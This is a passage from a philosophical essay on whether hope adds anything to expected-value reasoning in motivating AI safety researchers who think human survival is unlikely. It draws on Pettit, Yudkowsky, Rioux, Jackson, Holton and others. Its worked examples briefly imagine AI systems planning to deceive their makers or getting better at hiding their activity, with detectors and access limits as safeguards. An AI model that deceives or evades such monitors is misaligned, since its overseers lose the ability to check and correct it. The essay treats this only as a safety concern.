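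The advice about feelings is sound as far as it goes, since gloom about what nobody can change doesn't help. But it tells people what they should do, and premise 3 is about what they can do. Someone who could always feel the blow and then carry on as normal would not need dignity points, outs or acceptance. Speyer borrows the computing term *underflow*, which is when a number too small for a computer to store gets rounded to zero. He separates odds so tiny that no sensible decision theory should act on them from odds that merely feel like zero to a particular person. At 2%, the calculation still works, so if someone feels nothing when she looks at the result, the problem is with her feelings, and telling her to carry on maximising only repeats what she already knows.

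The post ends with Frodo wishing that the Ring had not come in his time, and Gandalf replying that people can only decide what to do with the time they are given. The author may have thought the argument needed some support.

### Deciding to stay sane

In *Eliezer’s Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky explains how he copes with the end of the world, a question journalists often ask him. He gives three methods and doubts that anyone else could use them. First, he dislikes the cliché of a character who goes mad as doom approaches, and refuses to write himself that way. Second, he remembers that the end of the world is not about him, so he has no wish to dwell on his feelings about it. Third, he simply decides to stay sane.

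In 2022 Yudkowsky used dignity points to offer readers a way to feel proud of their part in a losing effort. In 2025 he criticised people who make a catastrophe into a story about themselves, including those who do it through guilt. That criticism seems at odds with dignity points, at least with the joke about the hundred points one earns for oneself. It is closer to the benevolence that Greaves and her colleagues describe, in which a person wants the world to go well and doesn't mind who improves it.

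His explanation of how he decides is most relevant to premise 3. He describes a trick for getting out of bed, which he says he rarely uses. He pictures himself getting up in a few seconds and lets the picture turn into movement. The picture feels like a prediction, but he treats it as a plan and avoids forming any belief about how likely he is to get up. He stays sane in a similar way, by refusing to rehearse the idea that he will break down. If plans can produce action without a prediction of success, then low expectations need not reduce effort as much as expectancy-value models imply.

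Getting out of bed is a poor test of Yudkowsky's trick, however, because a person who decides to do it almost always can. A safety researcher at 2% knows she can go to her desk but doubts that it will do any good, and the trick does nothing about that doubt. One reader objected that staying sane requires knowing what to do as well as what not to do, especially for people whose sense of meaning depended on leaving something behind in a world that continues. Someone replying in the same discussion proposed a minimal plan, "Stay still, die quietly", to follow until one thinks of something better. That plan is better than panic, but somebody who followed it would do no safety work.

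The methods may still help more people than Yudkowsky expected. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write about them, said he had noticed himself becoming melodramatic about the risk and found it helpful to hear that he could choose not to be. People need to stay emotionally steady to keep working for years, although steadiness doesn't give them a reason to do the work.

### How much the calculation does

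These accounts are a skewed sample, because most people who write about coping with doom either found it hard to cope or were asked for help. Someone who calculates the expected value of their work, finds it satisfactory and gets on with it has little reason to write an essay, so premise 3 may be true for many researchers. The writers are also describing their own motives, which people often misjudge, and hardly any of them say how much work they did before and after changing their attitude.

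Even so, these people tend to use the calculation, if they make it at all, to decide which work is worth doing or to reassure themselves that some work still is. Something else motivates them to do it. Ladish relies on hope, and his example is a fair reply to the claim that hope at grim odds must involve self-deception. Bloom relies on an idea of how a good person lives, aysja on courage, and Rodriguez at times on guilt. Carol may have only habit. So premise 3 looks too strong if it means that the judgement alone keeps people going, but these cases don't support the view that only hope can help.

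## Hope as an assumption one acts on

Premise 4 of the redundancy argument holds that hope adds nothing to a person's reasons or plans except distortion. The most direct philosophical objection to this premise is in Pettit's *Hope and Its Place in Mind* (2004). Pettit argues that hope keeps people going when their own beliefs about the odds would make them give up, and he explains how by comparing hope with precaution.

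### Planning for a higher bill

People renovating a house are often advised that, once they have agreed a price with the builder, say $100,000, they should plan everything else, including furnishings and designs, as if the bill will be about $110,000. They can do this while still believing that the builder is reliable and will probably charge $100,000. Philosophers call this *acceptance*, which means acting as if something is true, whether or not one believes it.

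The assumption is useful even to someone who comes to believe the higher figure, because beliefs change. You might learn that some material has fallen in price and feel tempted to order a better kitchen, but if you have settled on $110,000, you ignore the news.

Pettit thinks this can still be consistent with expected-value reasoning. The advice may make you realise how bad it would be to run out of money halfway through. If you dread that enough, planning for $110,000 can have the highest expected value even though you still think $100,000 is likelier. So an adviser could get the same behaviour by telling you to keep your probabilities as they are and remember how much you would hate an overrun.

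He gives two reasons for preferring the plain figure of $110,000. Few people could follow the other instruction, because it requires some decision theory and more knowledge of their own probabilities and values than people normally have. They would also be swayed by every change in the evidence or in their feelings, whereas a fixed figure is stable enough to plan around.

Many safety researchers know decision theory well, but they can't get their own probabilities from it, and the one in ten million in the worked example was only a guess. The point about stability applies even more clearly to them, because someone who follows AI news could revise her estimate of the odds of survival every week, and her enthusiasm for the work might rise and fall with it.

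### What hope protects against

On this account, hope works in the same way as precaution, except that the person wants the outcome she assumes, and the aim is to keep her from losing heart rather than to protect a client from an unexpected bill. Someone who thinks she will probably fail may stop trying, which makes failure certain. Despair can do harm even when she can't affect the outcome, because a person who despairs of avoiding a war may also neglect things she could do something about.

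For Pettit, to hope is to act as if the wanted outcome will happen, or has a good chance of happening, to avoid losing heart. He calls this "cognitive resolve". It differs from optimism, which he describes as a spontaneous and perhaps unconscious habit of forming cheerful beliefs. A hopeful person adopts the assumption on purpose and can say so. She may have reason to adopt it even when she feels optimistic, because the evidence could look worse tomorrow.

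His clearest example is a venture with a 10% chance of success. Many people find such odds depressing, and discouragement may lower them further. If they put their hope in success instead, they can give the venture "the 10 percent chance it really has". Hope keeps people from lowering the odds by making less than a full effort, but it doesn't raise the odds above what a full effort would achieve.

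The same could be true of the safety researcher whose career would add one in ten million to humanity's chance of survival. That figure assumes she works properly. If discouragement halved her useful work, her career would save 400 expected lives instead of 800, and hope that prevented this loss would be worth the other 400. She could gain this benefit without misjudging the odds.

Pettit concedes that a creature with no feelings, like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, might do best by processing only the facts. Premise 4 may therefore be true of Spock, but it is false of anyone whose effort drops when the odds look bad and recovers when they act on a more hopeful assumption. The philosophical disagreement thus depends partly on how often people lose heart, and Pettit offers little evidence about that. He calls the common belief that hopeful patients cope better "anecdotal", and Bury's puzzle experiments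 didn't test odds low enough to settle the matter. Yudkowsky evidently expected people to lose heart, since that was his reason for proposing dignity as a goal.

Groups can lose heart too. Each member needs some confidence that the others will do their share and that their combined work will be enough, but private beliefs seldom provide it. Pettit suggests that members solve this problem by openly agreeing to act as if everyone will contribute and the effort will succeed. The group stops working together when members return to their private estimates. This fits AI safety fairly well, because one researcher can do so little alone. Even if her work is worth doing whatever the others do, she may find it hard to continue for decades among colleagues who privately believe the effort is hopeless.

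### Make-believe and bad planning

Pettit argues that acting as if the odds were better than they are isn't necessarily self-deception, because a hopeful person can admit to herself and everyone else that the evidence is poor, and explain that she is acting on a brighter assumption for practical reasons. The builder's client likewise says that the quote is probably right and then budgets for more. Both people act as if something were true without believing it, so neither holds a false belief.

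He allows that a hopeful person may ask friends not to take her through all the evidence, because her hope might not survive hearing it. He thinks she is still not deceived, since she knows what she is refusing to hear and why. That seems right for a patient who has already chosen a treatment and whose doctors are watching the scans. But a safety researcher also has to monitor the evidence herself. She may be one of the few people able to find out if her method for controlling an AI system is failing, and she can't do so if she avoids the evidence.

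In *What May I Hope?* (2014), the philosopher Sabine Döring doubts that this kind of hope is even practical. She reverses the renovation example by imagining a homeowner who wants to stay out of debt but thinks she probably won't. By Pettit's rule, the homeowner should keep her spirits up by acting as if she will certainly stay solvent, which could easily bankrupt her. Döring prefers the proverb about hoping for the best and preparing for the worst, and she thinks Pettit's own examples follow it too. He mentions seriously ill patients, and prisoners whose hope helped them survive the Nazi concentration camps. She argues that a patient who accepts a dangerous treatment is trying to avert death, and that the prisoners would have had no reason to fight for their lives if they had taken survival for granted.

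This is a good objection to acting as if success were assured, but Pettit also offers the weaker assumption that success has a good chance. A patient who puts up with a harsh treatment is acting as if it had a good chance of working. The homeowner is a harder case. She will cut her spending if she assumes that being careful gives her a good chance of staying out of debt, but she will order the better kitchen if she assumes that debt is unlikely whatever she does. Pettit's definition permits both assumptions, but only the first gives her a reason to be careful. This fits the climate studies, in which engagement was most strongly associated with hope about actions people could take.

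Döring also objects that Pettit gives people reasons to make themselves hope but no reasons to hope. She imagines a bridegroom whose only reason for hoping his marriage will succeed is that hoping serves his interests. For her, hope is an emotion in which someone feels that a valuable thing is possible. Whether Pettit's assumption counts as hope matters little to premise 4. But if Döring is right about the emotion, a researcher might decide to act as if her project had a good chance and still feel nothing, and then the assumption might not restore her energy.

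### How convenient assumptions compound

The objection from within AI safety is that people who start acting on hopeful assumptions make bad plans and don't know when to stop assuming. In the post that proposed dignity as a goal, Yudkowsky imagines someone with a clever scheme for saving the world that almost certainly won't work. This person asks whether they should act as if it will, since everyone dies otherwise. Yudkowsky says no, because the same reasoning would justify assuming that the next unwelcome fact is false too, and the one after that.

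Suppose a researcher assumes that her method for aligning AI works, that it will go on working in far more capable systems, that the leading company will adopt it, that its rivals will wait, and that she has five years to finish. If each of these has a one in five chance and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00032, or about 0.03%

Her plan may be excellent if all five assumptions hold, but they almost certainly don't all hold. Even if each had a 50% chance of being true, all five would be true only about 3% of the time. The real figure could be higher if they tend to come true together, for instance because a company willing to adopt her method would also press its rivals to wait. People who reason this way seldom multiply the probabilities, or even count the assumptions. Yudkowsky remarks that if there were a good expected-value argument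 for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it only once.

Yudkowsky also thinks they will miss the openings that do appear. He thinks that if humanity survives, it will probably be because of a surprise nobody could have specified in advance, and because people were in a position to use it. Those people will have kept looking at their real situation, however bad, and kept some resources free. Someone who has spent years in an imagined world where her scheme works is less likely to notice the surprise or have the resources to use it. Her scheme also takes money and people away from more realistic work, and Yudkowsky thinks desperate schemes usually do active harm as well.

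The alignment researcher Paul Christiano is much more hopeful than Yudkowsky, but in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) he too warns against saying that one "might as well assume there's a hope". Even if alignment turns out to be easy, he argues, someone who assumed so would probably have guessed wrong about what makes it easy. He also points out that hopes for alignment can be disjunctive, meaning that humanity may need only one of them to come true. If ten independent routes to safety each had a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works would be 1 − 0.99^10, or 9.6%. Someone who assumes that her favourite route is the right one and ignores the others is relying on a 1% chance, about a tenth of the total.

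### Searching for outs without assuming them

Ladish recommends hope but accepts most of this. He says that playing to one's outs doesn't mean betting on one unlikely scheme, and admits that his card-game metaphor may encourage "comfortable improbabilities". He says people who have no outs should look for some rather than settle for the nearest thing to one.

He does defend working on one thing that has to go right even if the others are unlikely to. A researcher can do this without making another convenient assumption. Suppose survival requires both a technical method and an international treaty, and the treaty has a 10% chance whatever happens to the method. Research that raises the method's chance of success by one percentage point then raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points. The researcher can compare that figure with what other work would achieve, and may still find that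 the method is the best thing to work on. If she assumed the treaty would happen, she would credit her research with the full percentage point and overrate it tenfold.

Ladish also says that he has detached his "grimometer" because it wasn't helping him. He seems to mean that his estimate of the odds is still grim but his mood no longer follows it. That is close to what Pettit recommends, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't rule it out, since he objects to putting a false assumption into one's picture of the world and then planning from that picture.

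Pettit does disagree with him about how far the hopeful assumption should guide action. The builder's client makes his actual choices as if the bill will be $110,000, and Pettit wants hope to shape people's actions in a similar way. But if the bill comes to $100,000 after all, the client has $10,000 to spare, whereas someone who plans as if a good outcome were likely has made no preparations for failure. The client can also use experience of many past renovations to decide how large a margin to allow, while nobody has comparable experience to say how much hope to add to a 2% chance of survival.

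### Morale and planning

It therefore matters what a person uses the hopeful assumption for. Imagine a team building a detector that reads an AI system's internal workings and raises the alarm if the system is planning to deceive its makers. If the team works on nothing else, it has a 12% chance of finishing a detector that prevents a disaster. It could instead spend part of its time on a fallback, a set of strict limits on what the system can reach. This would reduce the detector's chance to 10%, but if the detector failed, the fallback would prevent the disaster one time in five. The chances of preventing the disaster are

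Detector alone: 12%

Detector and fallback: 10% + (90% × 20%) = 28%

The team sensibly chooses to do both. Some of the engineers find it hard to care about a detector with a 10% chance, so each morning they tell themselves that it can work, and they get on with it. Suppose that without this habit their work would suffer and the detector's chance would fall to 5%, while they would finish the more routine fallback in any mood. The overall chance would then be 5% + (95% × 20%), or 24%, which is four percentage points lower than with the habit. Their hope has no downside, because it doesn't influence what they build.

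Now suppose they bring the same assumption into the meeting where they divide up their time, and plan as if the detector alone had a 90% chance. Adding the fallback would still cost the detector a sixth of its chance, bringing it down to 75%. The sums would come out as

Detector alone: 90%

Detector and fallback: 75% + (25% × 20%) = 80%

The fallback now looks like a waste of time, so the team drops it, and the real chance of preventing the disaster falls from 28% to 12%. A thoroughly discouraged team that planned around the true odds would have had twice that chance. The hopeful team may do further damage if they tell the company that the detector will probably work, since the company might then release the system sooner. They would mislead nobody if they said instead that they give the detector a 10% chance of working and keep their spirits up by not dwelling on that figure. Pettit thinks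 hopeful people can do this openly.

Rodriguez habitually acts as if her work can make a difference. This assumption is safe even in the planning meeting, because it excludes only the worlds in which no plan of hers would help. But assuming that one particular plan will work also excludes the worlds in which that plan fails and a different one would have succeeded. In the example, those are the worlds in which the fallback prevents the disaster.

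Premise 4 holds when people use a hopeful assumption to choose a plan, because the assumption distorts the choice. But the premise is too sweeping, because the same assumption can improve how well people carry out a plan if they work worse when they dwell on poor odds.

### Whether people can keep the two apart

The builder's clients seem to do this easily, but nobody wants the bill to be $110,000, so they aren't tempted to believe it will be. People are tempted to believe hopeful assumptions because they want them to be true. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes some evidence of this, which Raymond Arnold came across while testing a workshop on planning. In separate sessions, he gave three junior alignment researchers a level of *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players usually learn by moving things around. He asked them to write out a complete solution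 before making any move, and to give each step a probability.

All three looked at their level for a while and concluded that it was basically impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, to which they gave a probability of about 70%. When it proved false, they found another assumption they wouldn't normally have believed and gave it about 70% too. The same thing happened a third time, though one of them eventually lowered the estimate to 60%. All nine predictions were wrong. If the stated probabilities had been accurate and the guesses independent, the chance of nine misses would have been about 1 in 38,000.

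The test was small, informal and slightly unfair. These puzzles have solutions by design, so a player who can see only one possible route has some reason to think it is the right one. The players mistakenly assumed that no other routes existed. Safety researchers don't have the same reason to trust the only route they can see, because nobody has guaranteed that AI alignment has a solution. A later group, which included more experienced people and several pessimists, did better. One member solved the level on the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate of success. A third gave each of three attempts roughly even odds and was repeatedly surprised by where the errors were.

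The three junior researchers needed a plan, and that need seems to have raised their confidence in whatever would make one possible, though nobody had told them to adopt an assumption for the sake of morale. In Pettit's terms, they had a practical reason to act on the assumption, and that reason also influenced what they believed. This effect is probably stronger for someone who expects everyone to die if her project fails.

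Arnold has no reliable cure, but he is more hopeful about researchers who list their basic assumptions, ask what they would do if the plan failed, and think through everything that would have to go right for their work to pay off. A researcher could do this at fixed intervals, writing down her real estimates beforehand and having a sceptical colleague present. Between reviews she could stop thinking about the odds and work as if the project had a good chance, as one reader of *Fighting without hope* does. She would keep most of the stability that Pettit values, because an ordinary week's news wouldn't change what she did. But she could no longer refuse the evidence when a review was due. If she can't stay hopeful on those terms, she needs another source of motivation, because she can't do the work responsibly without the reviews.

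## Whether keeping a commitment needs hope

Regular reviews keep a researcher realistic about the odds, but each review is also an opportunity to quit. Morton and Paul (2019), in *Grit*, explain why this is a problem for anyone who decides by expected value alone. They imagine a student who most wants a PhD but would also be happy as a lawyer. A poor grade, missed deadlines and slow feedback from her advisers may lower her estimate of her chances until law has the higher expected value, and by that standard she should then leave. Most difficult projects go through bad stretches like this, so a person who always chose the option with the highest expected value would need a lot of luck to finish one.

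The researcher who puts survival at 2% may be more likely than the student to drift out of the field. She can only guess at her marginal contribution, news about AI can change that guess from week to week, and at some odds her career has only slightly more expected value than giving money away. If only hope can keep her from drifting, the expected-value calculation could justify starting the work but not be enough to keep her doing it.

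### A felt future that contains success

In *Doing Valuable Time* (2018), Cheshire Calhoun suggests that people act partly on a felt sense of the future. Rioux's *Hope as a Source of Grit* (2022) describes her as treating this sense as largely unreflective and in the background of people's explicit beliefs. On her view, poor odds tend to fill this sense of the future with failure, and hope brings success back into it.

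Calhoun thinks that once a person has decided the pursuit is worthwhile, hope gives her no new reason to continue but keeps her acting on the reasons she had when she committed herself. Calhoun also accepts that hope could influence the decision itself only by distorting the person's probabilities. Calhoun can therefore grant that expected value justifies safety work. She disagrees with premise 3 because she thinks judging the work worth doing often isn't enough to keep a person doing it.

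Rioux finds the account unclear. A habit of picturing a good future might just be a sign of wanting it, and it is hard to see how a background sense of the future can have definite content without being a belief. She also objects that hope as Calhoun describes it makes no difference to what a person should decide. In her own example of two novelists, Gabriel and Jules want success equally and agree, after the same six rejections, that it is unlikely. Rioux wants to explain how it can be rational for Gabriel, who is hopeful, to continue and for Jules to stop, and her explanation relies on their attitudes to risk. But this objection doesn't count against Calhoun's claim about motivation, which could be true even if hope never changes what anyone ought to do.

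Calhoun's account raises a different difficulty for a pessimist, who has to sense a future she doesn't expect. Calhoun defines the relevant hope as hope of achieving one's ends through one's own efforts, and no single researcher can ensure that humanity survives. The future she senses could instead contain a finished experiment, or a technique that other people use. She can expect that future as well as sense it. But then she is relying on ordinary confidence about nearer goals, and a defender of the redundancy argument can accept that people need some of that.

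### Deciding without believing in success

A commitment might need hope from the moment a person makes it. In *Hope: A Solution to the Puzzle of Difficult Action* (2024), Rioux starts from two plausible principles: it is rational to believe something only if the evidence supports it, and a decision is serious only if the person believes she will carry it out. Together they create a problem for a smoker who has tried to quit five times. If he believes he will succeed this time, he goes against the evidence, and if he doesn't believe it, his decision isn't serious.

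The philosopher Berislav Marušić would let the smoker believe it. He restricts this to actions that are "up to us", meaning that we won't fail as long as we keep trying. In those cases, he says, a person should settle what she will do by looking at her reasons for doing it, rather than predict failure from her poor record. He thinks someone who cites such a record as an excuse for not deciding treats himself as an object with fixed properties, which Jean-Paul Sartre called bad faith.

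Rioux thinks someone can seriously decide to do something without believing they will do it. In Rioux's example, Betsy has a history of abandoned exercise plans but has decided to run a marathon. She believes neither that she will manage it nor that she will fail. She tries several training plans, runs with a partner and hires an expensive coach. Her decision is more than a decision to try, because it would be irrational for her not to register for the race, or to enter a bicycle race on the same day. She can also save some money for next year's marathon in case she misses this one, which would be strange if she were sure of running. *Resolutions and Strength of Will* recounts a similar case from Michael Bratman, the philosopher best known for work on planning. A driver intends to clear a log from his driveway in the morning but doubts that he can, so he books a tree company for the afternoon.

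Believing that she will succeed could even make Betsy's plans worse. Rioux describes someone who has decided to give up coffee and could take a long detour to avoid the café. If he already believes he will succeed, the detour seems unnecessary. Hope is compatible with such precautions. For Rioux, it means keeping one's attention on success as something possible, without letting the poor odds displace that thought. She says this attention helps Betsy look for new ways to reach her goal.

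But Rioux concedes that a decision can be serious without hope, though hope helps a person follow through. Her argument also needs adapting to AI safety, because the marathon is up to Betsy in a way that human survival is not up to any researcher. A researcher could keep trying for forty years and everyone could still die. Even on Marušić's view, she doesn't have to believe that humanity will survive. Doing the work is mostly up to her, and if she has a good record of sticking at jobs, she can believe on ordinary evidence that she will do it. Morton and Paul add that a person can sincerely commit to a goal while believing only that it is possible. If she also wants the goal, she has thin hope, which the redundancy argument already allows.

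Rioux's point about finding new methods is a better challenge to premise 4. An expected-value calculation compares the options a person has thought of, but it doesn't generate new ones. A researcher preoccupied with a 98% chance of extinction may stop looking for them, while one who keeps survival in view may search harder, as Ladish recommends in his essay on playing to one's outs. This would contribute to her plans without any distortion. But Rioux describes the link between attention and new ideas as contingent, and curiosity or good colleagues can also keep someone searching.

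Her account also suggests what a committed pessimist can honestly tell other people. Rioux argues that a smoker who has nearly set fire to his house shouldn't promise his family that he will stop, because a promise invites them to rely on something he has no good grounds to expect. He should tell them that he has decided to stop, that it will be hard and that he hopes to manage it. A researcher asking a foundation for money can likewise commit to the work without promising the result.

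### From belief to faith to hope

Commitments also have to outlast changes in the evidence. Jackson (2020) argues in *Belief, Faith, and Hope* that a person can rationally keep the same commitment while her attitude to its success changes. She may start by believing it will succeed. If the evidence worsens, she can move to faith, which needs less evidence than belief but requires some desire for the outcome. If it worsens further, she can still hope, provided her desire is strong enough.

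| Attitude | Evidence or confidence needed | Desire needed | Does it make acting as if the outcome will happen rational? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | High | None | In most cases |
| Faith | Medium | Medium | In all cases |
| Hope | Low | High | In many cases |

Suppose your brother has been missing for a long time and is probably dead. Finding him alive would be so good that you put up posters and spend a lot of time searching, as if he were alive. Jackson thinks this can be rational even when the odds are low. Her religious example is a believer whose credence in God falls to 0.2 after they experience serious evil, but who keeps praying and going to church because of how valuable it would be if God existed.

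Hope doesn't always justify acting this way, and Jackson uses a frozen lake to show the limits. In one version, you hope the ice is solid because crossing it would shorten your walk. If the ice is probably too thin, you should go round. In another, your child is trapped and you can reach the child only by crossing. You may now be justified in crossing the same ice at the same odds. Suppose it has a 20% chance of holding, and that falling in would be 1,000 times as bad as a shorter walk is good. Suppose too that saving the child is worth 10,000 shorter walks. Then

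Crossing to shorten the walk: 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1,000 = −799.8

Crossing to save the child: 0.2 × 10,000 − 0.8 × 1,000 = 1,200

Jackson explains the difference in the same way. She says that acting on a hope is more likely to be rational when the outcome is more probable, when there is more to gain if it happens, and when there is less to lose if it doesn't. She also assumes that rational action depends only on how the person takes the world to be and what that person values or desires. This is an expected-value calculation in which "hope" names a low credence combined with a strong desire. Jackson's argument therefore supports the redundancy argument, because a calculation that includes the low credence and the strong desire already includes everything that makes the action rational on her account.

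The calculation also shows that the value of searching depends on how much it improves the chance of finding the brother, which talk of acting as if he is alive can hide. If he has a 2% chance of being alive, and searching would raise the chance of finding him if he is alive from 10% to 30%, the search adds 0.4 percentage points to the overall chance of finding him alive. If the posters would make no difference, it adds nothing, however much you want him back. Safety work likewise adds nothing if Δ is zero.

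Morton and Paul object that hope makes most sense when people have no good alternatives, as in a serious illness or a concentration camp. Someone who could do well at several other things risks losing years by acting as if a very unlikely success will come. They compare her to a person who climbs a ladder as if it were sound while believing that it isn't. A safety researcher is partly in both situations. Extinction threatens her whatever career she chooses, but by choosing safety work she gives up the good she could have done in another career. That good is *B* in the formula for the value of the work, and she can judge whether giving it up is worthwhile only by comparing her options.

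Jackson also describes the opposite case, in which desire fades and belief keeps the person going. Someone who no longer feels like exercising may continue because she still believes the programme will make her healthy. Someone who expects extinction can't rely on a belief that humanity will survive. If her desire for survival fades too, the only belief left to keep her going is that the work is worth doing, which is the judgement premise 3 relies on.

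### Plans that resist reconsideration

Planning offers a way to keep a commitment without hope. Bratman argues that intentions are inherently stable. Someone who has decided to take the train doesn't reconsider driving at every corner. Because people have limited time and attention, they generally do better if they leave a settled plan alone until they find a significant problem with it. Pettit values a hopeful assumption partly for its stability, but a plan can be stable without any assumption about how things will turn out.

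Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, defines a resolution as an intention meant to defeat contrary inclinations the person expects to have. On his account, people keep resolutions by using willpower, which he compares to a muscle, to avoid reopening the question. *The Normative Power of Resolutions* gives the example of resolving to jump off a diving board, which means deciding to stop deliberating and just do it.

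Bales and Handfield (2021) set out a puzzle about why this is rational. Temptation often changes people's judgement as well as their desires, so at the critical moment a person may think that breaking the resolution is best. She then looks irrational either way, because keeping the resolution conflicts with what she now believes and breaking it conflicts with what she resolved. In a summary of his 2004 paper "Rational Resolve" on his *Bibliography* page, Holton answers that it can be rational not to reconsider at all. The resolute person would change her mind if she reconsidered, but she doesn't, so her judgement never changes.

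Holton's account avoids the odd idea that merely deciding to do something creates a reason to do it. A young smoker has good reason to stop soon but no particular reason to refuse this morning's cigarette. If she has resolved to stop today, the resolution doesn't make the cigarette any worse. Holton defends sticking to resolutions on the grounds that people who do so tend to achieve more of their long-term goals. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the intention to keep a resolution as easily as it undermines the original intention. If so, willpower needs support from something else, such as a fixed date for the next review.

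Discouragement also differs from a craving for a cigarette because it may be based on evidence, such as a failed experiment, that a method doesn't work. Morton and Paul think that people often abandon long projects because they lose confidence that more effort will bring success, though they accept that willpower matters too. A researcher who never reconsidered would be ignoring information she needs. Bratman himself says that when the stakes are high and a person can deliberate calmly and with little effort, there should be a presumption in favour of reconsidering occasionally. The researcher still has to decide how often to reconsider and how much evidence should prompt her to do so.

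### How often to recalculate

Suppose a researcher's work is in fact worth more than her best alternative, but she can only estimate its value roughly. She reviews it every quarter, using that quarter's results, and leaves the field for good if her estimate falls below the value of the alternative. In any quarter there is a 20% chance that bad luck alone takes the estimate below this line. If the quarters are independent, the chance that she passes all sixteen reviews in four years is

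0.8^16 ≈ 0.03, or 3%

She will almost certainly quit work that she should have continued. Suppose instead that she reviews her work once a year and averages the four quarters. If the errors follow a bell curve, averaging four of them halves their typical size, which reduces the chance of a false alarm to about 5%. Her chance of lasting four years becomes

0.95^4 ≈ 0.81, or 81%

Two other policies show where the improvement comes from.

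| How she reviews the work | Chance that good work lasts four years |
|---|---|
| Every quarter, on the latest quarter's results | 3% |
| Every year, on the latest quarter's results | 41% |
| Every quarter, on the average of all results so far | about 73% |
| Every year, on the average of that year's results | 81% |

Reviewing results less often helps, but most of the damage comes from treating each quarter's results as the only evidence. A researcher who kept a running average could review her work every quarter and still have a good chance of staying in the field. An ideal reasoner would do even better, because she would give each new result the right weight and account for both the chance that a poor estimate will recover and the difficulty of returning to the field after leaving it. Noise would hardly mislead her, so she would have little use for a rule against recalculating. The rule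 is for bounded agents, who find recent news vivid and easily forget older results.

Reviewing less often also has a drawback, which is that a person who should quit takes longer to notice. Suppose the work is worth less than the alternative, and each quarter's estimate has an 80% chance of showing it. The quarterly reviewer leaves after 1.25 quarters on average, while the yearly reviewer stays for about 4.2. If the work is good, the quarterly reviewer completes an average of only about 4.9 of the sixteen quarters, and the yearly reviewer completes about 14.8. The yearly policy therefore adds about ten productive quarters if the work is good and about three wasted quarters if it is not. If each quarter of good work gains as much as each quarter of bad work loses, the yearly policy is better whenever the work has more than about a 23% chance of being good.

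Expected-value reasoning can thus support a policy of not recalculating, and the researcher doesn't need hope to understand why. But the case for this policy is weaker if bad work does active harm, for example by speeding up dangerous AI. If each bad quarter loses ten times as much as a good quarter gains, the yearly policy is better only when the work has at least about a 75% chance of being good. When such harm is possible, she should list in advance the kinds of news that would trigger an immediate review, such as evidence that her method makes AI systems better at hiding what they are doing.

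### Carrying out the policy on a bad day

Under a review policy, the researcher shouldn't reopen the question in March, but the policy doesn't make her want to work that month. The 800 lives her career would save in expectation, spread over forty years of 250 working days, come to 0.08 of a life a day. She could know that this is well worth a day's work and still find it hard to start.

Holton's account suggests why hope might help here. He says people don't always use the willpower they have. A smoker who thinks refusing this cigarette won't lead her to refuse the next has little motive to refuse it, however strong her will. The researcher may feel the same about another day of work. The kind of sense that success is possible that Calhoun describes could make the effort seem less wasted, and so make the plan easier to keep.

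Some psychological research supports this. According to *Resolutions and Strength of Will*, Gabriele Oettingen and her colleagues asked people to imagine a future they wanted and then compare it with their present situation. Those who thought they could attain that future pursued it tenaciously, while those with low expectations tried less hard. A researcher who puts the odds of human survival at 2% might therefore lose energy if she repeatedly compared that future with the present. She could do better by applying the exercise to a goal she expects to achieve, such as finishing a test of a monitoring system by June.

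She can also make the plan more specific. Holton cites evidence that resolutions are much less effective without *implementation intentions*, which specify when and where a person will act. "At nine on Monday I will run the first test" leaves less to decide on Monday than "I will work on monitoring this year" does. Holton also thinks that resolutions often move people directly, without a further desire to keep them. When a resolution wavers, even a weak desire to be resolute may be enough if willpower is strong. He cites evidence that willpower tires like a muscle, but Morton and Paul cite a replication attempt by many laboratories that cast doubt on it. Still, on some days she may be able to keep a commitment to safety work just because it is in her diary, as she would an appointment.

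Hope therefore matters less to keeping a commitment than the argument about commitment first suggested. It can help someone carry out a plan that feels pointless, but so can routine, colleagues and deadlines. A researcher who has tried these and still can't work without hope does need it, and the redundancy argument is wrong about her. Because that argument's conclusion covers everyone who reasons by expected value, a few people like her would be enough to refute its claim about motivation.

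### When persistence becomes stubbornness

A policy that keeps people from abandoning good work over noisy evidence can also lead them to dismiss valid criticism of bad work. Morton and Paul try to distinguish the two cases. They point out that people can reasonably differ in their *evidential threshold*, the amount of evidence they require before changing their minds. They argue that a person who commits herself to a difficult goal may then raise her threshold for concluding that she will fail. A student who hasn't chosen a subject can rule out English after one disastrous paper, but if she has already committed herself to physics, one bad exam should not be enough to make her leave it.

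She doesn't ignore the exam. It may show that she needs to study differently, and she should remember it in case more bad results follow. If enough do, she will have to lower her confidence sharply. The raised threshold also doesn't justify expecting success at a goal that was hopeless from the start. If an adult has tried many times to run a mile in under ten minutes and always failed, resolving to become a world-class runner gives him no reason to expect that he will, because his earlier results still count.

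*No Grit Without Freedom* (2022) objects that Morton and Paul's view makes it hard to reconcile a person's thinking before and after she commits. The same exam result would have been enough to put the student off physics in September but isn't enough in October. The review example gives a partial answer. The result is equally strong evidence about her ability in both months, but she would lose more by dropping physics now than she would have by not choosing it, so it makes sense to wait for stronger evidence. This more clearly justifies a higher standard of evidence for quitting than a more optimistic belief about her chances.

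That distinction matters for a safety pessimist because she already believes success is unlikely, so she has no confidence in survival to protect. Her threshold should protect her judgement that the work is worth doing. More bad news about humanity's overall odds may have little bearing on that judgement, unless it also lowers her estimate of Δ. A series of results showing that her method doesn't work bears on it directly. She would be stubborn to respond by moving the line she had set for quitting, or by deciding afterwards that the tests hadn't been important.

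Persistence is also riskier for some people than for others. Morton and Paul quote an account of Princeton students who were struggling in organic chemistry, a course that medical schools treat as a gateway. Advisers suggested dropping the course and taking it again later or elsewhere. Most white and Asian students took the advice, but black students more often stayed, and many got low grades that endangered their chances of getting into medical school. Morton and Paul conclude that people with little money or support may do better to stay alert to signs of failure. A young researcher with no savings and a one-year grant has more reason to watch for such signs than a professor with a permanent post.

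A safety researcher's stubbornness also affects other people, because her project uses money and talent that could go to a better one. Morton and Paul note that an uninvolved observer doesn't need to guard against discouragement, and so has no reason to share her raised threshold. Her funders should therefore judge the results by their own standard, even if she needs a more forgiving one to keep working between reviews. She can also set different thresholds for the project and for the field. One year of poor results might be enough to drop a method, but she would need much more evidence to conclude that nothing she could do in AI safety is worth doing.

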